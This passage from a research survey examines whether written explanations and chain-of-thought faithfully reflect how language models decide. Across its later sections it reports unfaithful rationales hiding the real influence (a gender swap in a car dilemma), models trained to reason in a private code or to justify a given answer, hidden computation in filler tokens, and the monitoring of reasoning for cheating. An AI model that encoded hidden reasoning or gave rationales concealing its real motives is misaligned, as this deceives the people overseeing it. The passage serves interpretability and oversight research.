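Jacovi and Goldberg think people can understand a highlighted passage as either a summary someone made before deciding or evidence they collected afterwards. Having one model select the passage and another read it guarantees neither, because the selector may have made a hidden decision. A selector that never learned what the task was could produce a real summary, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no such selector.

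A proposed design called predict-select-verify reverses the order. A classifier $f$ reads the whole text $x$ and predicts a label $\hat y = f(x)$. A selector then looks for an extract $h$ for which $f(h) = \hat y$, and the system checks that the classifier gives the same label from the extract alone. Selecting an extract doesn't reduce accuracy, because the extract has no effect on the decision. The selector also has no reason to encode the label in its choice of extract.

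This is a more honest but weaker claim. The extract supports the decision but isn't necessarily the reason for it, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that it contains all the evidence. In the Iran example, "disappointed" would probably pass the check.

They make the evidence more useful by asking why the classifier chose one label over another. In one example, a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones belongs under business, but their classifier put it under science and technology. When they removed the headline, the classifier chose business. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the mistake. A developer can act on this finding even if the classifier also relied on other things.

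Zheng and colleagues object that a classifier may behave arbitrarily when most of a text is missing. Jacovi and Goldberg had trained theirs on randomly chosen extracts as well as full texts, which should reduce this problem. Zheng and colleagues would still prefer to select the extract before making the prediction, using a selector that people can understand.

### When it is enough to check the steps

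One could reply that sufficient text is useful however the writer produced it, as long as someone can check it. Suppose a system answers that 8,051 is not prime because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can check the multiplication, whether the system found the factors by a clever method, remembered them or guessed.

The reply works when the text contains everything the conclusion depends on and people agree on how to check each step. Proofs, calculations and short deductions from stated facts meet these conditions. A successful check shows that the answer is right, which is often all people want to know.

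The restriction doesn't make the stated steps the explanation when a judgement has an undisclosed motive. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader given only the first explanation would also choose to continue straight, so the text is enough to predict the answer. The text is also coherent and contains no false statement about the accident. Only the swapped case shows that the stated principle did not decide the answer.

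The same problem would arise if a bank's system refused a loan and gave a short employment history as the reason. The history may be short, and that may be a good reason to refuse, but an applicant who wants to dispute the decision needs to know whether the system lends to other people with the same history.

Mayne and colleagues measured how often explanations help with questions like this. Other models predicted how a model would answer a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

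$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

A rise from 80 to 86% would score 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11 to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, so explanations of judgements contain information about how a model decides. However, 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, and nothing in the text identifies them.

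### Steps that do no work

Three cinema tickets cost £14 each, and someone pays with a £50 note. The reasoning text is "Three tickets cost £42. The change from £50 is £8. The answer is 8." If we change £42 to £45, a predictor that copies the last line still answers 8. The best reply to this problem is that the original derivation is correct and a person can check it, but the predictor didn't use it. To test whether a predictor uses the steps, we can delete the £8 and the final 8, then change £42 to £45. A predictor that works from the remaining text should answer 5.

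Recent measurements suggest that reasoning steps often have no effect on the answer or are interchangeable. Basu and Chakraborty presented one sentence of the reasoning by itself and found that, for most general-purpose models, this was usually enough to recover the answer. Scalena and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the answer had settled, which shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy. A reader that can't see the question would probably need more of the text.

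Two measures are meant to separate an explanation's useful content from an answer it gives away. One is leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), from Hase and colleagues, which averages the accuracy gains from leaking and non-leaking explanations. An explanation leaks if the predicting model, called the simulator, gets the answer from it without seeing the question.

Here is an invented example with 100 explanations.

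| Group | Explanations | Correct from the question | Correct from both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 76 | 35 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 13 | 5 points |

Together, the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 60 to 89%, a gain of 29 points. LAS is only (35 + 5) / 2, or 20 points, because it weights the two groups equally. Each non-leaking explanation therefore counts four times as much as a leaking one. With human e-SNLI explanations, about 97% of which leak, the other 3% determine half the score.

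LAS is a poor fit for a text bottleneck. The bottleneck requires text from which a reader can answer without the question, and LAS counts all such text as leaking, whether it is a full derivation or just the answer. If the bottleneck works perfectly, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. Hase and colleagues stress that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad, but they still tried penalizing a writer during training when the simulator could answer from the explanation alone. Markovian training rewards the writer in that case. In one system on CoS-E, the penalty reduced leakage from 86% to 75%. Only one of the four changes in LAS they measured with this method was statistically significant.

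A high LAS also doesn't mean that the explanation came before the answer. On CoS-E, human explanations scored 14.7. A system that wrote an explanation to fit each answer option, much as NILE does, scored 10.3, while one that wrote a single explanation before answering scored 3.8.

*RORA* deals with leakage differently. It first trains a very simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and marks the words that this model relies on most. The simple model can't follow an argument, so those words probably give the answer away. A second model then rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer, while the correct answer stays the same. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them. The score is how much the explanation raises the evaluator's log-probability for the correct answer, compared with a model that has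 only the question.

One StrategyQA question in the test data is about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The table shows average scores on the dataset for explanations like this and for three altered versions.

| Explanation | RORA | RORA without its leakage controls | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
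| Human facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| Human facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | undefined |
| The question restated as a fact | 0.043 | 0.505 | 0.131 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | undefined |

With the controls, adding the answer hardly changes the score, and the answer alone scores low. LAS ranks the restated question above the human facts, which is clearly wrong.

RORA's evaluator receives the question, so its score doesn't show whether the text is sufficient without the question. The method also doesn't check whether an explanation is true. A phrase such as "not every" in an e-SNLI explanation can reveal the label and also be part of the argument, so training the evaluator to ignore such phrases may discard real content. Mathematics problems would need a different version, because the method generates an alternative for every possible answer.

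### Wording that gives the answer away

In Zheng and colleagues' version of label encoding, a selector keeps the first word of a positive review and the first two words of a negative one, so the reader only has to count them. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether form alone predicts a real system's decision. For Lei's method on film reviews, a classifier given only the positions of the selected words predicted the decision 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the extract's length and its numbers of capitals and punctuation marks reached 58%, compared with 51% when those features came from the full review. For FRESH, the two figures were 54% and 52%. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the reader may not have used these signals.

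Freezing the reader works well against codes like the one based on word counts, but it doesn't help with conventional phrases such as the sentence forms in e-SNLI.

Paraphrasing the reasoning text directly tests for a private code, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the form. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested this on models trained to reason badly. One wrote its reasoning in a fixed code, one wrote about an unrelated problem, and one was given the answer in its prompt and justified it. They compared the answer's probability before and after paraphrasing the text, replacing it with irrelevant reasoning, or removing it. Paraphrasing identified the model that used a code, irrelevant reasoning identified the one that wrote about another problem, and removal identified the one that justified a given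 answer.

The results are encouraging but come from obvious cases. The code replaced numbers and key terms with other words, so anyone reading the text could tell that something was wrong. On one of the three tasks, the signal from paraphrasing also weakened as training continued. Their scoring formula has a weakness too. With $p$ for the original probability and $p'$ for the probability after removal, the score is

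$$\frac{\log p - \log p'}{-(\log p + \log p')}.$$

A fall from 90% to 10% scores 0.91 and a fall from 99.9% to 99% scores 0.82, so a text that hardly affected the answer can look almost as necessary as one that determined it.

Paraphrasing also tends to preserve conventional phrases. "Not every patient is a man" might become "Some patients aren't men", which still suggests the label "neutral". A test for reliance on such a phrase has to keep the phrase and change the content, as Kumar and Talukdar did when they swapped explanations between sentence pairs.

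### What the reader adds

Suppose the question is what time it is for Lena, and the reasoning text is "It is noon in New York, and Lena is in London." A capable reader answers 5 p.m. by supplying the five-hour time difference itself. For a few weeks of the year the difference is only four hours, because the two countries change their clocks on different dates. During those weeks, a person could check both statements in the text, find them correct and not notice the assumption that made the answer wrong.

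Every text relies on some shared knowledge, so it is harmless for the predictor to fill gaps in the reasoning when a person would fill them the same way, but the two often differ. Hase and colleagues predicted the answers for 600 examples themselves and compared their predictions with their model's. People were better at predicting people's answers, and models at predicting models' answers, by about 13 points on average. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. Training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved other models the most, but people rated that reasoning the hardest to understand and predict.

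A model can also do computation that it doesn't write out. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted meaningless text, Claude Opus 4.5 could use the extra tokens to satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition alongside its main task. Deleting the question and the writer's internal states stops the reader from using the results of such computation directly. But those results can still affect the writer's choice of words, and the reader can do its own unwritten computation on any facts in the text.

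The best test of what the predictor adds is to have people answer from the same text. If the predictor succeeds where they fail, someone can look for the missing fact, add it to the text and have them try again. Another test is to delete a fact that the argument needs. If the predictor still gives the same answer and nothing else in the text reveals that answer, the predictor probably supplied the fact itself.

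## What the restriction costs in accuracy, and when the reader should see the question

Some systems lose no accuracy when the question is hidden, while others lose more than 13 points. The table shows pairs of results, one with the question hidden and one with it visible, and its last column lists anything else that differs within a pair. The T5 results come from Wiegreffe and colleagues, the CASE result from Wang and colleagues, and the Markovian results from Viteri and colleagues. Figures are accuracies, except those for FRESH, which are macro-F1 scores out of 100.

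| Task | System | Hidden | Visible | Difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, human explanations | T5 | 97.7 | 98.7 | −1.0 | Nothing |
| CoS-E v1.0, human explanations | T5 | 84.8 | 90.4 | −5.6 | Nothing |
| CoS-E v1.11, human explanations | T5 | 68.6 | 80.8 | −12.2 | Nothing |
| e-SNLI, generated explanations | T5 | 89.1 | 89.3 | −0.2 | Nothing |
| CoS-E v1.0, generated explanations | T5 | 53.5 | 57.1 | −3.6 | Nothing |
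| ARC-Challenge | CASE, three models | 84.1 | 85.3 | −1.2 | Nothing, but the mask hides the question only partly |
| Fifteen-number sums | Llama, Markovian | 98.0 | 97.0 | +1.0 | Writer's training |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama, Markovian | 79.9 | 78.6 | +1.3 | Writer's training |
| SVAMP | Llama, Markovian | 42.3 | 43.3 | −1.0 | Writer's training |
| GSM8K | Llama, Markovian | 57.1 | 63.3 | −6.2 | Writer's training |
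| MMLU | Llama, Markovian | 55.5 | 68.7 | −13.2 | Writer's training |
| Film reviews | FRESH | 94 | 95 | −1 | Best of four variants when hidden |
| Single-sentence sentiment | FRESH | 81 | 90 | −9 | Best of four variants when hidden |
| SNLI | Recurrent networks, 2018 | 81.7 | 84.0 | −2.3 | Design |
| SNLI | NILE | 88.1 | 90.9 | −2.8 | Scoring method |
| MultiNLI | NILE | 61.3 | 72.9 | −11.6 | Scoring method |
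| ProofWriter | Selection-Inference with halter | 78.3 | 79.9 | −1.6 | Design and size |
| Science with distractors | Selection-Inference with halter | 55.9 | 60.3 | −4.4 | Design and size |

The other differences can affect accuracy more than the restriction does. On CoS-E v1.0, the text-only pipeline scored 16 points below a model that answered directly. Letting the reader see the question recovered only 3.6 of those points, and most of the loss came from poor explanations.

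### Where the losses come from

The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly when the text can include everything needed to predict the answer. For example, a running total replaces the numbers already added, and an e-SNLI explanation usually makes sense without the sentence pair. The loss grows when the text omits information found in the question, as ordinary CoS-E explanations do, or is too short to repeat the details that matter.

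MMLU and ARC-Challenge don't fit this pattern neatly. Both are multiple choice, and Viteri and colleagues allowed 150 tokens of reasoning on MMLU but only 50 on ARC-Challenge. Yet the restriction lowered accuracy by 13 points on MMLU and not at all on ARC-Challenge, so neither the answer options nor the token limit can explain the loss alone. Some MMLU questions include long passages or legal cases, which probably contributes to the loss there.

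Viteri and colleagues' tests with damaged text suggest that the restricted model's good result on ARC-Challenge may not reflect good reasoning. Cutting off the beginning of the text lowered the restricted model's score by 44 points more than the unrestricted model's, while cutting off the end lowered it by only 7 points more. The restricted model therefore seems to put the decisive information near the start, possibly by naming an option straight away. On GSM8K the end mattered more, as expected if the model works towards its answer. A small loss of accuracy can mean either that the text contains good reasoning or that the writer learned to state the answer early.

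### Restating the options

Suppose a reader must choose the letter that answers this question without seeing the question or its options: "Which planet takes longer to turn once on its axis than to orbit the Sun? (A) Mercury (B) Venus (C) Mars (D) Jupiter." The answer is B.

| Reasoning text | Words | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Venus turns once in 243 days and orbits the Sun in 225." | 12 | Guess a letter |
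| "Venus, option B, turns once in 243 days and orbits the Sun in 225." | 14 | Copy B |
| "The options are A Mercury, B Venus, C Mars and D Jupiter. The right one takes longer to turn once than to orbit the Sun. Venus turns once in 243 days and orbits the Sun in 225." | 37 | Compare the two periods and answer B |
| The first two sentences of the previous text | 25 | Answer B from its own knowledge of astronomy |

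The 12-word text contains the facts that decide the question, but the reader can't tell which answer letter they support. Restating the options and the condition recovers the lost accuracy and triples the length. It also reveals the question to the reader, as the last row shows. If $r$ contains all of $q$, then $p(a \mid r)$ and $p(a \mid q, r)$ describe the same prediction, so withholding $q$ has no effect.

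"Bottleneck" can mean that all information has to pass through the text, or that the text is too short to carry all of it. When the text restates the question, all information still passes through it, but it is no longer too short. A length limit can keep it short. But a writer limited to 20 words can still name the letter of the answer, even though it can't restate the question, so a tight limit favors texts that give away the answer over texts that let the reader work it out.

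### Reasons to show the reader the question

One reason to show the reader the question is better accuracy. Another, which Wiegreffe and colleagues stress, is that people write explanations to complement a question, so hiding the question changes the reader's task.

The reader can even respond more to the reasoning text when it also sees the question. On StrategyQA, Wang and colleagues replaced their trained Llama model's reasoning with reasoning for a different answer. This changed 99% of the model's answers when it could see the question and 75% when the mask covered the whole question. Facts support "yes" or "no" only in relation to a particular question, so a reader that can't see the question can't always determine which answer the facts support.

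A reader who sees the question can also reject a bad explanation. In one StrategyQA example, the question is whether every astronaut has survived their space journey. A language model asked to support "yes" wrote that astronauts have died in space and mentioned the Challenger disaster. A reader who sees the question can tell that this explanation supports "no".

### PINTO: a reader trained to doubt damaged explanations

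The astronaut example comes from *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which is by a different group from CASE. *PINTO* gives its reader both the question and the explanation, and trains it to depend on the explanation.

The writer is GPT-NeoX, a frozen language model with 20 billion parameters. Its prompt contains seven worked examples, the new question, all the answer options and one option to support. As in NILE, the writer produces a separate explanation for every option, so that it doesn't settle the answer before the reader begins. The reader is T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters. It scores option $a_i$, with explanation $r_i$, by

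$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\log P(a_i \mid q, A, r_i)}{m_i},$$

where $A$ is the full set of options and $m_i$ is the number of tokens in the option. This is the average log-probability per token, so long options aren't at a disadvantage. The option with the highest score is the answer.

With intact explanations, training pushes all the probability towards the correct option. The reader also trains on damaged explanations. For each batch, Wang and colleagues either block attention to the explanations entirely or replace 30% of their tokens with random ones. The target probabilities for these batches are

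$$Q'(a_i) = (1 - \varepsilon)\, Q(a_i) + \frac{\varepsilon}{n},$$

where $Q(a_i)$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, $n$ is the number of options and $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. With five options and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, for example, the target is 0.6 for the correct option and 0.1 for each of the others.

Under this target, the correct option stays the most probable for any value of $\varepsilon$. The reader therefore learns to be less confident when the explanation is missing or garbled, but it still learns to find the right answer from the question if it can.

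The table shows accuracy, averaged over four runs, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The CoS-E questions come from CommonsenseQA, and OpenBookQA and QASC are about science.

| Reader | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 58.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| Explanations, ordinary training | 59.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 37.5% |
| Explanations, question sometimes hidden in training | 59.6% | 51.5% | 57.6% | 35.4% |
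| PINTO | 61.7% | 60.9% | 58.9% | 37.8% |

PINTO did best throughout. Its gain on CommonsenseQA is clear, since runs varied by only about 0.3 points. The gain on StrategyQA is less clear, because runs varied by 2.7 points, about as much as PINTO's lead over the reader without explanations.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness with LAS, the leakage-adjusted score, applied to the reader's own predictions. On CommonsenseQA, LAS rose from 18.8 with ordinary training to 24.2 with PINTO. With RoBERTa-Large as the reader, PINTO was still slightly more accurate than ordinary training, but its LAS was no higher (29.4 for PINTO, 29.5 for ordinary training).

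### Reasons to hide it

A reader that sees the question can do well without using the text, and PINTO's tests suggest that its reader often did. In one test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-NeoX write explanations for the right options but for a randomly chosen wrong question. These explanations lowered PINTO's accuracy by only 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA, so its reader can't have been using the explanations much. Ordinary training gave even smaller drops, of 0.9 and 0.4 points, so PINTO did make the reader depend more on the text. The test is somewhat lenient, because the explanations still described the right options.

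The size of the writer also made little difference to accuracy. PINTO scored 61.1% on CommonsenseQA with explanations from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 61.3% with explanations from GPT-3 (175 billion). This suggests that the reader did not rely heavily on the content of the explanations, since better explanations should otherwise have produced better answers.

Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, compared a PINTO-style pair of models with a single model that wrote both the explanation and the answer. When they swapped in explanations from other questions, the single model's accuracy fell more than the pair's. The single model's explanations also had a higher LAS. Yeo and colleagues suggest that a model can align an answer more closely with an explanation it wrote itself. Their single model could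 still see the question, so the result is evidence against splitting the work between two models but doesn't show that hiding the question is unnecessary.

When the reader sees both the question and the reasoning text, researchers have to measure how much it depends on the text. Jia and colleagues compare the answer probabilities with and without access to the question, but they found this comparison unreliable for a model that was nearly certain of its answers. In their code-repair experiment, the measure fluctuated with the small amount of uncertainty that remained, so they gave more weight to gradients. Deleting the question avoids this problem because the reader can then learn about the question only from the text.

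### Options in between

If the reader sees the answer options but not the question, 12 words of reasoning are enough for the planet problem. The reader can match "Venus turns once in 243 days and orbits the Sun in 225" to option B, Venus. The drawback is that the options also reveal something about the question.

This doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, where the options are always the same. For StrategyQA, the CASE group instead left part of the question visible. The table shows results for their trained Llama model as the mask covered more of the question. The last three columns give the share of answers that changed after each replacement.

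| Share of question masked | Accuracy | Reasoning replaced with dots | Reasoning replaced with reasoning for a different answer | Question replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8% | 32.6% | 99.2% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 74.4% | 85.2% | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| 80% | 76.6% | 93.0% | 83.4% | 48.0% |
| 100% | 71.4% | 95.0% | 74.6% | 65.0% |

The model was about equally accurate with none of the question masked and with all of it masked. Accuracy peaked with 80% masked, the setting the group chose for its main results, but this peak is probably partly luck. It was the best of 11 settings on the same 500 questions, and accuracy was only 73.0% with 70% masked and 73.8% with 90% masked. Masking about half the question looks like a reasonable compromise, because the model's answers then depended on the reasoning far more often than with the whole question visible, and they still usually matched the reasoning's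 conclusion when that conclusion changed.

Another option is to hide the question during part of training and show it when the system is in use. The third row of the PINTO table reports results for a reader trained this way. It scored almost six points lower on StrategyQA and two lower on QASC than a reader with ordinary training, and slightly higher on the other two datasets. The StrategyQA result makes sense, because "Astronauts have died in space" doesn't determine a yes or no answer without the question, so training on such examples teaches the reader little. CASE and the update mask from Jia and colleagues also hide the question during part of training. None of these methods stops the finished model from using the question when it is shown.

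A system can also have one reader answer from both the question and the reasoning text, then run a second pass that predicts an answer from the text alone. If the two answers differ, the system flags the case for a person. This follows the order of predict-select-verify, and it does not reduce accuracy because the check never changes the answer.

The table at the start of the section gives a rough idea of how often such a check would flag an explanation. On human explanations from CoS-E v1.11, the two readers' accuracies differ by 12.2 points, so they must disagree on at least 12.2% of the questions. On e-SNLI the minimum is about 1%. Many of the flagged explanations would be sound but rely on the question for a detail. Agreement shows only that the text is sufficient. A text that states the answer will nearly always pass, so the system should remove stated answers before the second pass.

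### Which design suits which purpose

An auditor who needs to know that each decision followed from the recorded text should hide the question from the reader that decides. Deleting the question is safest, because a mask leaves the writer's internal states in place. The reader should be frozen and should see the answer options only where the task requires them. If the loss of accuracy is too great, the next best choice is the agreement check, with a person reviewing the flagged cases. In either case, the auditor must also vary the question to find influences that the writer left out, such as an applicant's sex in a loan decision.

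Monitoring a model for shortcuts or cheating requires reasoning that mentions what influenced the answer. It doesn't require a restricted reader, and text sufficient to predict the answer can still omit those influences. CoT Gradient, from Jia and colleagues, is a better fit because the model kept mentioning the wrong hints it followed and lost no accuracy on ordinary problems. The method also needs no second model to judge the text. A monitoring team should track how much the answers depend on the text throughout training, since a single measurement gives little indication of whether that dependence is weakening.

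A weaker model that learns from explanations will normally have the question too, so tests of the explanations should show the question and remove the stated answers. PINTO's results suggest giving a small model explanations to read before asking it to write its own. On CommonsenseQA, T5 scored 58.7% without explanations and 61.7% as PINTO's reader, but only 52.0% when trained to write an explanation and then answer. The comparison is a little unfair to the model that wrote explanations, because it learned from GPT-NeoX's attempts at the questions, and GPT-NeoX was right only 38% of the time. After training on CommonsenseQA, PINTO's reader also did better on unfamiliar questions from OpenBookQA, scoring 34.9% compared with 32.1% for T5 without explanations.

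If accuracy is all that matters, the reader should see the question. Developers should still compare that reader with a model that answers directly, because generated explanations can lower a reader's accuracy, as they did on CoS-E.
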